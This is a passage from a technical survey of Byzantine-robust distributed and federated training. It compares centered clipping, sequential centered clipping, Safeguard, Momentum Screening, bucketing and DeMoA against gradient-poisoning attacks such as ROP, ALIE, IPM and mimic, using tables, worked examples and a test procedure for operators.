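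The figure of nearly 35 points is especially relevant because it comes from the 2021 paper's default radius at β = 0.99. A smaller radius helped in some cases and hurt in others. With τ = 0.1 at β = 0.99, accuracy under ROP on CIFAR-10 was 64.8% with identical data, 16 points better than with τ = 1, and 18.2% with different data, 8 points worse. This roughly matches the calculation above if momentum brought the honest vectors close together in the first case but not in the second.

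Under ROP, the trimmed mean did at least as well as clipping on every dataset except MNIST, where the difference was negligible. Özfatura and colleagues had set the attack to target clipping, so the comparison favours the trimmed mean. When they varied ROP's other settings on CIFAR-10 with identical data at β = 0.99, the trimmed mean's worst result was 58.9%, compared with 48.4% for clipping and 44.7% for the geometric median. They also found that a larger z makes the attack considerably stronger against the trimmed mean, which has no fixed radius to limit it.

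These variations also show how much knowing the centre contributes to the attack. The next table gives the accuracy of clipping on CIFAR-10 under three versions of the attack, all with a perturbation of length 1 at right angles to the target.

| What the attack is built on | Same data, β = 0.9 | Same data, β = 0.99 | Different data, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mean only | 69.4% | 71.3% | 57.4% |
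| Direction mostly from the centre, start at the honest mean | 63.6% | 59.3% | 43.1% |
| Direction mostly from the centre, start at the centre | 46.2% | 49.3% | 28.9% |

With identical data, clipping reaches about 86% accuracy under mild attacks. An attacker who ignores the centre therefore still lowers accuracy by about 15 points at β = 0.99, and one who uses it lowers accuracy by another 22. A sufficiently long and steady perturbation defeats the default settings by itself, so hiding the centre can solve only part of the problem.

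With λ = 1, the attacker uses only the centre, so it needs the last two models and the learning rate but not the honest workers' vectors. This attacker is much more realistic than the omniscient one in the formal problem, and it still reduced accuracy to 40.1% at β = 0.9 and 57.0% at β = 0.99 on identical data.

The damage depends strongly on the number of attackers. The next table again uses CIFAR-10 with identical data, β = 0.99 and τ = 1.

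| Byzantine workers out of 25 | ROP | ALIE | IPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| 2 | 79.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 65.9% | 85.9% | 85.3% |
| 5 | 48.9% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 40.3% | 75.2% | 84.1% |
| 12 | 25.0% | 40.0% | 82.4% |

The proof for clipping covers only one or two attackers. In that range, ROP lowers accuracy by at most about 7 points, but with three attackers the loss is severe. IPM hardly reduces accuracy even when almost half of the workers run it, so IPM at this strength (ε = 0.2) is a weak test of a defence. Momentum matters most when there are few attackers. A single ROP attacker reduced accuracy to 60.4% without momentum, but only to 85.1% at β = 0.99.

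Özfatura and colleagues also varied the number of clients from 10 to 100, keeping a fifth of them Byzantine. ROP was the most damaging attack in 56 of 64 combinations of rule, number of clients and momentum. ALIE sometimes did more harm to the trimmed mean than ROP did when there were 50 or 100 clients.

They conclude from the training loss that ROP drives the model to a saddle point, where the true gradient is zero. The loss curves don't establish this, and the drift explanation suggests that the model stops where the true gradient is not zero. Training stops when the aggregate is zero. Since the attackers contribute a steady push, the honest gradients must balance it, so they can't be zero. Training from that point without attackers could therefore make progress immediately.

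### Sequential centered clipping

Their reply to the attack is a new aggregation rule, sequential centered clipping (S-CC), which changes the centre several times within each round. The server works as follows:

1. It sorts the workers by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the previous aggregate, and cuts the sorted list into three clusters.
2. It forms small groups, called buckets, by drawing one worker at random from each cluster until no workers are left. With 25 workers, this gives nine buckets.
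3. It averages the first bucket and clips the average around the previous aggregate. The result becomes the centre for the second bucket, and so on.
4. The centre after the last bucket is the new aggregate.

The random order makes most of the centres hard to predict. The sorting is meant to separate the attackers. Colluding workers that send similar vectors end up in the same cluster, and each bucket takes only one worker from that cluster.

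Özfatura and colleagues report that S-CC improved accuracy under every attack in their CIFAR-10 tests, whether workers had identical or different data. They recommend using it with β = 0.9, which brought accuracy close to the level reached without attackers. A version that clips twice matched that level under ROP at every β they tried, but did no better than ordinary centered clipping under the other attacks. They present these results as training curves and give no convergence proof.

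They also acknowledge that under ALIE, the attackers' similarity to the centre can vary enough to place them in different clusters, and one bucket may then contain several of them. Momentum reduces this risk by making the workers' vectors more alike. However, an attacker who knows how the server sorts vectors could deliberately send ones with different similarities to spread the attackers across all three clusters. The experiments use attacks designed for other rules and do not include one like this.

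Before using the algorithm as printed, an operator should also check how its result depends on which bucket comes last. When a bucket's average lies within τ of the current centre, it replaces the centre completely. Suppose the centre is 0, τ is 2, and three buckets have averages of 1.0, 0.9 and −5. In this order, the centre moves to 1.0, then 0.9, then −1.1, so the aggregate has the wrong sign. If the bad bucket comes first, the centre moves to −2, then 0, then 0.9. The last bucket can move the aggregate by up to τ, whereas a single worker in ordinary centered clipping can move it by only τ/n.

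A wide radius also removes most of the noise reduction from using many workers, because the output may be the average of a single bucket. With 25 workers and buckets of three, one bucket contains only one worker. Giving each bucket a weight of one ninth would avoid both problems, but the experiments used a different rule.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Later papers often use centered clipping as a baseline, but their settings differ and they rarely test it against attacks designed to defeat it. *ProDiGy* (2025) runs it with τ = 10 and three steps, after mixing each vector with its nearest neighbours to strengthen the rule, and tests it against ALIE, IPM at two strengths, label flipping and sign flipping. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) includes the rule both alone and with bucketing.

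*Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (2025) compares centered clipping with six other rules. Under IPM on CIFAR-10, centered clipping reached 58.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. DnC, which removes outliers along the direction in which the vectors vary most, scored highest at 62.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The geometric median reached 55.4%. These differences are too small relative to the spread to rank the rules reliably.

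Neither *ProDiGy* nor the gradient-skewness paper lists ROP among its standard attacks, and the gradient-skewness paper does not include S-CC among its seven rules. The evidence for S-CC described here therefore comes only from the people who proposed it, and the same is true of the accuracy losses under ROP.

Survey tables can also overstate what has been proven. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences in federated learning, lists centered clipping with the condition 2f + 1 < n, which allows far more Byzantine workers than Theorem IV covers. The table correctly lists identically distributed data as an assumption of the method.

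### A test procedure

The following tests check for the weaknesses found so far. They need a trial environment where the operator controls every worker and can make some Byzantine.

1. **Train without attackers.** Compare clipping with plain averaging, using the same number of honest workers, the intended β and data divided as in the real deployment. A radius that is too small shows up here as slow or failed training. Record the distances of the vectors from the centre in the same run.
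2. **Compute attacks on the momenta.** The mean and standard deviations for ALIE must come from the vectors that honest workers send, in the same form of momentum. An attack computed on raw gradients may be much easier to withstand, because its shift stands out among averaged vectors.
3. **Attack around the known centre.** Let the Byzantine workers send the previous aggregate plus a perturbation of length τ in a fixed direction. Try the direction used by ROP, a different fixed direction, and one that opposes the honest mean. If the server tunes its own radius, the attackers should use the current value.
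4. **Run plain averaging with worker momentum under the same attacks.** If it does as well as clipping, the attacks are not testing the clipping. Add an attack with very long vectors, which plain averaging cannot survive.
5. **Repeat with several seeds.** Five per setting is a reasonable minimum. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, the difference between two rules has a standard error of 5.6 points with two seeds each and 3.5 with five. Report the individual runs too, because an average of 52.7% can conceal one run that worked and one that collapsed.

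The strength of each attack also needs tuning. *ProDiGy* searches for the strength that moves the server's output farthest from the honest average. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) repeats such a search in every round for IPM and averages accuracy over the last 50 of 800 rounds and over four seeds. Such a search finds the largest error in a single round, but the alternating-sign experiment showed that this may not be the error that accumulates most. For time-coupled attacks, it is safer to fix the direction and strength for a whole run, try several values, and keep the one that gives the lowest final accuracy.

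Even thorough tests cover only known attacks. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* reports that clipping did no harm in its experiments and often helped, but notes that other attacks might damage clipping more than methods without it. ROP did this to the 2021 defaults, which had withstood all four original attacks. An operator should therefore add new attacks to the tests as they appear, and rerun the tests whenever the model, the batch size or β changes, because each change alters the distances that the clipping radius has to fit.

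## Choosing between clipping and excluding suspected workers

Clipping limits each worker's influence in a round without requiring the server to decide which workers are attackers. The server can also keep a record of what each worker has sent and remove any worker whose record drifts away from the rest. The lower bound of Theorem II does not apply to this method or to worker momentum, because both follow individual workers over time.

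### Running sums that expose a drift

In *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li introduced this approach for convex losses. They assume that the minimum lies within a known distance D of the starting point x₁, and that every honest gradient lies within a distance V of the true gradient with certainty. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds worker i's new gradient gᵢ to a running sum Bᵢ.
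2. It adds the inner product ⟨gᵢ, x − x₁⟩ to a second running sum Aᵢ, which is a single number.
3. It picks three reference values. For the numbers Aᵢ, this is the median. For the sums Bᵢ, it is any sum that has more than half of all the sums within 4V√(TC) of it. For the new gradients, it is any gradient that has more than half of them within 2V.
4. It permanently removes worker i if Aᵢ is more than 4DV√(TC) from its reference, Bᵢ more than 4V√(TC), or gᵢ more than 4V.
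5. It takes a step with the gradients of the remaining workers.

Here T is the planned number of rounds and C = log(16nT/p), where p is the chance of failure that the operator accepts.

The thresholds rely on the noise in an honest worker's gradient having mean zero, given the earlier rounds. A sum of such noise terms is called a martingale, and its terms partly cancel. By an inequality that Pinelis proved in 1994, the length of the sum after t rounds exceeds V√(2t·log(2/p)) with probability at most p, however many parameters the model has. With high probability, the sums of any two honest workers therefore stay within 4V√(tC) of each other in all rounds at once.

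The running total of a constant bias grows in proportion to t, so it eventually crosses any threshold that grows like √t. Suppose 25 workers train a one-parameter model for 10,000 rounds, p is 0.01, and each honest gradient is off by +1 or −1. Then V is 1, C is about 19.8, and the threshold is 17.8√t. An attacker adds 0.25 to its gradient in every round.

| Rounds t | Typical honest drift, √t | Attacker's bias, 0.25t | Threshold, 17.8√t |
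|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 178 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 250 | 563 |
| 5,100 | 71 | 1,275 | 1,271 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2,500 | 1,780 |

The printed algorithm uses the final threshold of 1,780 from the start, which delays the removal until about round 7,100. An attacker with a bias of 0.05 would reach only 500 and never be removed. But an attacker who avoids removal can have an average bias of at most about 0.18 in a run of 10,000 rounds and 0.02 in a run of a million, so the damage shrinks as the run gets longer.

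The second sum, Aᵢ, catches attackers who change direction as the model moves. In the convex proof, the harm from an error e at the point x is proportional to ⟨e, x − x*⟩, where x* is the minimum. This inner product equals ⟨e, x − x₁⟩ + ⟨e, x₁ − x*⟩. The test on Aᵢ limits the total of the first term over the run, and the test on Bᵢ limits the total of the second.

The printed constant in the removal distance for the sums Bᵢ appears to be too small. The reference sum may belong to a Byzantine worker, and an honest worker's sum can then be up to 8V√(TC) away from it, far enough for the server to remove that worker. Doubling the removal distance fixes this.

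For any Byzantine fraction δ below one half, the excess loss at the average of the visited points is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

LD²/T + (DV/√T)·(1/√n + δ)

This matches the paper's lower bound for convex problems, apart from the first term and the logarithms. When noise dominates, the number of rounds is proportional to 1/n + δ². With 5 attackers among 25 workers, this gives twice as many rounds as without attackers, whereas the short form of Theorem VI gave six times as many.

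However, V bounds the largest possible noise, while σ in Theorem VI bounds only its variance. For the rare large gradients in the proof of Theorem II, V² is about 6σ²/δ, so δ²V² is again proportional to δ. So the better dependence on δ helps only if the largest noise is not much larger than the typical noise.

### Safeguard: two windows instead of one long record

When a server judges workers by a sum over the whole run, an attacker can behave honestly for many rounds and then use all its permitted deviation at once. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this against the 2018 method on a neural network, which the method's convex guarantee does not cover. Four of ten workers behaved honestly except during five consecutive epochs, when they multiplied their gradients by −5. The server did not catch them because their total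 deviation stayed within what an honest worker might accumulate. When the attack began in the first 75 epochs, the network's weights diverged within one epoch.

Their own method, SafeguardSGD, keeps two sums per worker, one over a short window of T₀ rounds and one over a longer window of T₁ rounds. Each sum resets to zero at the end of its window. In each round the server picks a reference sum for each window, much as before, and removes any worker whose sum in either window is more than twice that window's threshold from the reference. The thresholds grow like √T₀ and √T₁. The server then averages the remaining workers' gradients and adds a little random noise to the step.

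Anyone implementing the theoretical version would make the thresholds n times too wide by copying them from the lemma that sets them. The algorithm divides each gradient by the number of trusted workers before adding it to the sum. The proof divides the thresholds by n as well, but the lemma does not.

Safeguard has a stronger guarantee than clipping with worker momentum. Theorem VI guarantees only a small gradient, which a saddle point also has. Safeguard's theorem guarantees that, for a constant fraction of the rounds, the model is at an approximate local minimum, where the gradient's norm is at most ε and the loss has no direction with curvature below −√ε. The two windows correspond to two parts of the proof. About 1/η rounds are enough to show that the loss falls where the gradient is large, but showing that the model leaves a saddle point takes 1/√ε times as many.

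This difference matters more under attack than in ordinary training. Near a saddle point the true gradient is small, so a small error can cancel it and keep the model there. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes such points as "fake local minima created by Byzantine machines" and proposes another method that escapes them.

The stronger guarantee needs on the order of d·(δ² + 1/n)/ε⁴ rounds, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, the factor d makes this bound useless for planning. If the operator needs only a small gradient, one window is enough, the added noise is unnecessary, and the bound no longer depends on d. Both guarantees assume that the second derivative of the loss changes smoothly, which Theorem VI does not require.

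### How well Safeguard caught attackers

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine, and windows of one and six epochs. Without the attackers' gradients, accuracy was 91.7%. Under ALIE with a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, Safeguard removed all four attackers within 150 rounds and reached 91.8%, while none of the other rules tested exceeded 34%.

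The recorded distances fit the drift explanation well. After 100 rounds, a shift of 0.3σ adds up to 30σ, while two honest sums typically differ by about 14σ. A Byzantine sum should therefore be about 2.2 times as far from an honest sum as two honest sums are from each other. In the experiment, honest sums were 5.3 to 6.3 apart at round 100, and Byzantine sums were at least 12.5 away from honest ones.

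They also designed an attack against their own method, Safeguard, in which Byzantine workers reverse the gradient and scale it to 0.6 of its length. Safeguard removed no workers, and accuracy fell to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.0% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100. At a scale of 0.7, the server began to catch some of the attackers.

The rival rules were weak baselines. Under sign flipping, plain averaging reached 81.4% accuracy, higher than any of them. The version of the geometric median tested had to return one of the received vectors, so it could not average out noise. None of the rivals used worker momentum, and centered clipping was not among them. Each reported accuracy is the best test result from three runs with different learning rates.

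### One huge vector

Karimireddy and colleagues found a gap in Safeguard's printed algorithm. In each round, the server works out a new list of trusted workers but updates the model using the old one. A worker that has behaved well so far can therefore send a vector of any size, and the server applies it once before removing the sender.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, again with four Byzantine workers among ten. The attackers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸ at either round 1 or round 2,000. At the learning rate of 0.1, these vectors move each parameter by about two million in one step. Safeguard excluded the attackers from the next round on, but training did not recover. Clipping with τ = 100 withstood the attack even without momentum, because it lets the attackers move the whole parameter vector by at most 4 in that step.

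This comparison comes from the people who proposed clipping, and sending a huge vector is the attack that clipping handles best. Neither paper compares the two methods under ALIE or IPM, the attacks that both methods were designed to resist.

The gap is also easy to close. According to a footnote in the revised Safeguard paper, the server can catch any gradient more than 2V away from the majority by adding a check from the 2018 method, which compares the current gradients before it averages them. The server could also take its step with the new list, which it has already computed. The 2018 method filters first and still has a proof, at least for convex losses, although Karimireddy and colleagues consider the delay necessary for the analysis. In a note on the 2021 paper, Allen-Zhu and colleagues call the two sets of results "not directly comparable" because the assumptions and guarantees differ.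 The note does not discuss the huge-vector test.

### Thresholds and noise

Karimireddy and colleagues also object that Safeguard needs different thresholds for different attacks. They cite thresholds of 1 and 2 for bit flipping and 2 and 7 for label flipping, and point out that an attacker can switch attacks after the operator has tuned the thresholds.

The revised Safeguard paper largely addresses this. For each worker, the server finds the distance from that worker's sum within which just over half of the workers' sums lie. The worker with the smallest such distance, S, becomes the reference, and the server removes any worker whose sum is farther from the reference's than 1.5 times the larger of S and 5. (One sentence in the paper has "min" where the rule needs "max".) The paper uses the same rule for all attacks, but the 5 comes from the length of gradients at the start of training on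 this task, so a new task needs a new value. Clipping has this problem too, because its accuracy depended strongly on the radius when workers used momentum.

The strict limit on noise, which rules out even Gaussian noise, is harder to work around. Allen-Zhu and colleagues state without proof that their results also hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large deviations are as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. That would cover Gaussian noise but not heavy-tailed noise.

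On a finite dataset, the noise at any given x has a largest possible value, but the operator has to know it. In the all-honest problem from the proof of Theorem II, one gradient in 30 is 5.48σ lower than the others. If the operator sets V = σ, the 2018 method's check on current gradients removes an honest worker the first time it draws one of these, so almost no workers would be left after 300 rounds. Setting V = 5.3σ keeps every honest worker but makes the thresholds for the sums 5.3 times as wide, so a given bias takes 28 times as many rounds to cross them.

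### What a mistake costs

Clipping an honest worker's vector too much loses part of its contribution for one round, while excluding the worker loses its data for the rest of the run. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal "a decision of high risk".

Safeguard can reduce this risk by readmitting all workers at the end of each long window. The theorem still applies, because its proof only requires the set of attackers to stay fixed within each window. Readmission also lets a machine that failed temporarily return, but it lets attackers resume their attack too. In the CIFAR-10 setup, a six-epoch window lasts 3,000 rounds, so ALIE attackers whom the server catches within 150 rounds are active for at most 5% of the time. Without a check on current gradients, each reset would also let attackers send another huge vector.

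Exclusion is especially risky if honest workers have different data. If an honest worker has unusual data, its true gradient differs from the others' in much the same way every round, so the sum of its gradients drifts in a straight line, as an attacker's does. Both exclusion methods assume that all honest workers draw from the same data.

### Dropping outliers for one round

*Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives* (Murata, Niwa and colleagues, 2024) combines exclusion with worker momentum. In its method, Momentum Screening, the server keeps a worker's momentum vector if at least half of all the vectors lie within a distance τ of it, then averages the vectors it kept. The server repeats the test from scratch each round, so a worker dropped by mistake can return in the next one. The momentum vectors are running averages, so they still carry information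 from earlier rounds. The operator doesn't need to know δ, and a faster version of the test takes time roughly proportional to the number of workers.

Suppose that no two honest vectors are ever more than ρ apart, and that τ = ρ. Then all honest vectors pass. A Byzantine vector that passes must lie within ρ of at least one honest vector, and so within 2ρ of all of them. The attackers can therefore move the average by at most 2δρ, so the squared error is at most of order δ²ρ². Clipping achieves the same order under this hard limit on distance, so the improvement over δρ² comes from the assumption about noise rather than from dropping vectors. Murata and colleagues accordingly assume light-tailed noise, and a limit on gradient length that barely affects the result.

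Screening fails more abruptly than clipping if the operator chooses too small a distance. In a model with many parameters, any two honest vectors are about 1.41σ apart, where σ is now the typical distance of an honest vector from the mean. An ALIE vector with z = 0.25 is only about 1.03σ from each honest vector. At τ = 1.2σ, every honest vector fails the test and every Byzantine one passes, so the server averages only the attackers' vectors. Too small a clipping radius slows training but does not exclude the honest vectors.

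### Which to use

| | Clipping with worker momentum | Safeguard | Momentum Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven goal | Small gradient | Local minimum | Small gradient |
| Honest noise | Limited variance | Hard limit or light tails | Light tails |
| Byzantine share in the proof | Up to 10%, or below a third with the self-tuning radius | Below 50% | Below 50% |
| Cost of misjudging an honest worker | Shortened vector for one round | Lost until the next reset, or for good | Lost for one round |
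| Vectors the server stores between rounds | 1 | 2 per worker | None |

Exclusion suits a datacentre where one operator shuffles the data, the machines keep their identities, and a trial run can measure the noise. It also identifies machines for the operator to inspect, which clipping does not. Clipping is safer for federated training on people's phones, because honest devices differ and the server may not be allowed to store a record of each person's gradients.

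An operator can also clip and use the running sums as an alarm, without removing anyone automatically. Over long periods, sums of momentum vectors work almost as well as sums of gradients. With β = 0.99 and a well-chosen radius of about 0.07σ, a worker that runs the ROP attack drifts by at least 0.07σ per round. Its total drift equals an honest worker's after about 200 rounds at the latest and is five times as large by round 5,000. A rescaled ALIE attacker would take about 80,000 rounds to stand out as clearly, but it does far less damage. These figures are calculated for workers with identical data, and an operator should confirm them in a trial before relying on the alarm.

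## Adapting the method when clients differ, drop out or change sides

The guarantees for worker momentum assume that all honest workers draw from the same data, take part in every round and never change sides. Federated training breaks all three assumptions. Phones hold different data, most are offline or busy at any given moment, and malware can take over a phone or disappear from it during a run.

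### Different data leave a permanent error

Let fᵢ be the loss on client i's data and f the average of these losses over the honest clients. The heterogeneity ζ² bounds the average of ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² over the honest clients. When ζ² is above zero, two clients can send different gradients even if neither gradient is noisy.

Momentum cancels most of the noise but not the difference between ∇fᵢ and ∇f, which stays nearly the same from round to round. For a random pair of honest clients, the long-run spread is therefore about

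ρ² ≈ 2·(ασ²/(2 − α) + ζ²)

A higher β shrinks only the first part. The next table uses the one-parameter example again, with σ = 1, μ = 0.1, the median as the server's rule and 5 ALIE attackers among 25 clients. The last column assumes the clients' true gradients follow a normal distribution with ζ = 0.5.

| β | Excess loss, same data | Excess loss, different data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
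| 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.0016 | 0.080 |

Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss tenfold when clients have the same data, but it has little effect when their data differ, because attackers can then hide among the differences between clients.

In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that worker momentum with a robust rule brings the average squared gradient down to the order of

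cδζ² + σ√((LF/T)·(cδ + 1/n)) + LF/T

As in the identical-data guarantee, the last two terms shrink toward zero as training continues, but cδζ² remains. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid an error of order δζ².

A small example shows why. Suppose 90 of 100 clients always send the exact gradient μx and the other ten always send μx − G. If all are honest, the average gradient is μx − 0.1G and the minimum is at 0.1G/μ. If the ten are attackers, the minimum is at 0. The server can't use records of earlier rounds to tell these cases apart, because honest clients with unusual data would send the same vectors as the attackers in every round. If it settles halfway between the two minima, the squared gradient is 0.0025G² in both cases. Since δ is 0.1 and ζ² is 0.09G² when all are honest, this error is about 0.28δζ².

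### When large models escape the floor

If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, all honest gradients reach zero at the same point, so the differences between them disappear during training. Karimireddy and colleagues model this by replacing the fixed bound ζ² with B²‖∇f(x)‖², which shrinks with the gradient. This assumption removes the permanent error.

However, the theorem requires B² < 1/(60cδ). With 5 attackers among 25 clients (δ = 0.2) and c = 2.5, B² must be below 0.033, so a typical client's gradient may differ from the average by at most 18% of the average's length. Clients that each hold only a few classes of images probably differ by much more. The true limit may be far looser, since *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* cites a necessary condition of δ < 1/(2 + B²), which allows B² up to 3 at δ = 0.2.

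The server's rule must also become stricter as the honest clients' vectors get closer together. Clipping does this with the self-tuning radius but not with a fixed one.

### Bucketing: averaging in small random groups

When clients hold different data, rules that look for a typical vector face a second problem, because there may be no typical client. Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their MNIST test, in which some digits are rare, with 20 honest clients that each held different digits. Krum and the two medians again gave too little weight to the rarer digits.

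The mimic attack exploits differences between honest clients. All Byzantine clients pick the same honest client and send copies of its vector in every round. With 5 attackers among 25 clients, that client's vector counts six times. Filtering out suspicious vectors doesn't help, because an honest client computed the one being copied. The overweighted client pulls the model in much the same direction each round, so the bias accumulates, and momentum doesn't remove it.

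With bucketing, the server applies its usual rule to the averages of random groups of s vectors.

Suppose seven honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4, and one attacker sends −20. The honest average is 1.71, but the median of all eight values is 0, so the three clients with unusual data have no effect. Bucketing with s = 2 averages the values in random pairs before taking the median. One possible draw gives the pairs (0, 4), (0, 4), (0, 4) and (0, −20), whose averages are 2, 2, 2 and −10, with a median of 2. Other draws can land further from the honest average. Over all 105 ways of forming the pairs, the mean of these medians is 1.14, and their mean squared error from the honest average is 0.62, compared with 2.94 without bucketing.

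Averaging vectors in groups of s reduces the squared distance between honest vectors by a factor of s. But one attacker corrupts a whole group, so the Byzantine share can rise by the same factor, from one in eight to one in four in the example. Krum and the medians benefit because their error is of order ρ² even when there are few attackers. If the server makes the groups as large as the rule can tolerate, with s = δmax/δ rounded down, the spread falls to about δρ²/δmax. An error proportional to the spread is then of order δρ², as the definition of a robust aggregator requires. For the coordinate-wise median, the proven bound also grows with the number of parameters.

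Centered clipping with a suitable radius already has an error of order δρ². Bucketing multiplies δ by s and divides ρ² by s, so it should change little. The accuracies on MNIST with different data and s = 2 agree with this:

| Rule | No attackers, rare digits | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
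| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Plain averaging does at least as well as every robust rule under the mimic attack, so the attack doesn't test clipping. It shows how badly Krum and the medians can handle honest clients' updates. Karimireddy and colleagues also ran bit flipping, label flipping, IPM and ALIE on clients with different data. Bucketing improved almost every rule under almost every attack. Worker momentum alone was not enough against IPM and ALIE.

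### What to change when data differ

Karimireddy and colleagues recommend groups of two. Training converged faster with larger groups in their tests, but groups of two were good enough and still worked when nearly a quarter of the clients were Byzantine.

Before bucketing, an operator should check what share of spoiled groups the aggregation rule can tolerate. Bucketing 25 clients with s = 2 gives 13 groups, and 5 attackers can spoil 5 of them, or 38%. The geometric median tolerates that share in theory, but Krum and clipping with the self-tuning radius do not, so those two are safer without bucketing at this level of attack. With 2 attackers the share is at most 15%, which all three rules tolerate.

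This makes the assumed δ an important choice. Karimireddy and colleagues describe it as a measure of how hard a successful attack is, since an attacker has to control that fraction of the clients. They suggest that operators who expect few attackers set δ between 0.05 and 0.1, which barely slows training, and that anyone who claims robustness state the value used.

The operator needs a new trial run to set a fixed clipping radius, because momentum no longer brings the vectors close together. Bucketing, which averages the vectors in groups of s, reduces their typical distance from the mean by a factor of about √s, so the operator should measure distances on the group averages. The bucketing paper uses τ = 10/(1 − β) throughout, which suits the library form of momentum. At β = 0.99, this gives τ = 1000, ten times the 2021 default.

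An alarm based on running sums should use the vectors from before bucketing, and its threshold should allow for the drift of honest clients with unusual data.

### How a sample can have a Byzantine majority

A server with many clients usually asks only some of them for a vector in each round. Even if attackers are a small minority of all clients, they can be a majority of those selected. If 20% of a large population is Byzantine and the server selects five clients at random, the chance of three or more attackers is

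10·0.2³·0.8² + 5·0.2⁴·0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

This happens about once every 17 rounds. The next table gives the same calculation for larger samples.

| Clients selected per round | Rounds with a Byzantine majority | Expected number in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 579 |
| 15 | 0.42% | 42 |
| 25 | 0.037% | 4 |
| 51 | 0.00008% | 0.008 |

When attackers hold the majority in a round, a rule that uses only the received vectors cannot distinguish honest vectors from malicious ones. Attackers can behave well until such a round and then all send (x − x₀)/η, where x₀ is the starting model. If the server accepts this vector, its next step of −η times the aggregate returns the model to x₀ and undoes all the training so far. Clipping around the previous aggregate limits the damage, but attackers can try again in every round where they hold the majority.

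The simplest remedy is to select more clients. About 50 are enough to make a Byzantine majority very unlikely at δ = 0.2. But some rules need a larger margin. In 1.8% of rounds with 51 clients, at least a third are Byzantine, which is too many for the self-tuning radius. The server should also choose clients at random, because if it accepts the first ones to respond, attackers can gain a majority by always being available.

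Selecting only some clients each round also means that their momentum includes older gradients. If a client takes part in one round in ten, an average over its last 100 gradients goes back about 1,000 rounds. The operator should therefore lower β or the learning rate as participation falls.

### Reusing the vectors of absent clients

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* proposes DeMoA for systems that can't select enough clients. The server stores one momentum vector for every client. In each round it updates the vectors of the clients that took part, then applies its robust rule to all n vectors, including those it didn't update. The Byzantine share of these vectors is therefore δ in every round, regardless of which clients take part.

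Each client takes part independently with probability p. Its vector changes as follows:

- If client i takes part, mᵢ ← (1 − αp)·mᵢ + α·gᵢ(x).
- If it does not, mᵢ ← (1 − αp)·mᵢ.

Averaged over the random selection of clients, this update is ordinary momentum in which the new gradient has weight αp. It needs no extra messages because the server can shrink the absent clients' stored vectors itself.

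An alternative is to leave an absent client's vector unchanged and to use the usual factor 1 − α when the client takes part. For a stored vector v and an exact gradient g, this version has variance α²p(1 − p)·‖g − v‖², because v and g enter the update with opposite signs. The variance is small when the stored vector resembles the current gradient, which is also when reusing the vector makes sense. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* rejects this version for having a higher variance, but incorrectly gives that variance as α²p(1 − p)·(‖v‖² + ‖g‖²).

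If the stored value and the true gradient are both 1 and α = p = 0.1, DeMoA changes the value to 1.09 when the client takes part and to 0.99 when it does not. The alternative leaves it at 1 in both cases. The published experiments do not include the alternative, so an operator should test both.

### What DeMoA guarantees

For h honest clients, the main terms of the convergence bound in the 2026 conference version are

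cδζ² + σ√((LF/(pT))·(cδ + 1/h))

When clients hold different data, choosing them at random adds more noise, which also fades as T grows. Compared with full participation, pT replaces T. At p = 0.1, training therefore takes about ten times as many rounds, but each round uses a tenth of the clients, so the total number of gradients stays about the same. The permanent error cδζ² does not grow when fewer clients take part. If the differences between clients shrink with the gradient, as they do for a model that fits every client's data, the permanent error disappears here too.

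The theorem also limits the Byzantine share to

δ < 1/(60c·(B² + α(1 − p)))

For c = 10, α = 1, B = 0 and p = 0.1, the limit is 0.19%. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* calls the condition mild because the limit does not fall to zero as p shrinks, but the experiments use a share of 20%, about a hundred times the limit. The theorem sets a smaller α for longer runs, which raises the limit. At α = 0.01, with the other values unchanged, it is 18.5%.

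The term α(1 − p) comes from the jumps between values such as 1.09 and 0.99. Even if all clients have the same data and no noise, their stored vectors differ because they took part in different rounds. For a constant gradient g, the standard deviation of a stored vector settles at ‖g‖·√(α(1 − p)/(2 − αp)). At p = 0.1, this is 21% of the gradient's length for α = 0.1 and 65% for α = 0.9. Attackers can hide inside this spread. The spread shrinks as the gradient shrinks, so it slows training but adds no permanent error.

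### The DeMoA experiments

The main tests used 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and centered clipping with τ = 10 and three steps. The attackers ran ALIE, IPM, bit flipping, label flipping or mimic. Two baselines aggregated only vectors from participating clients, one with plain gradients and one with momentum.

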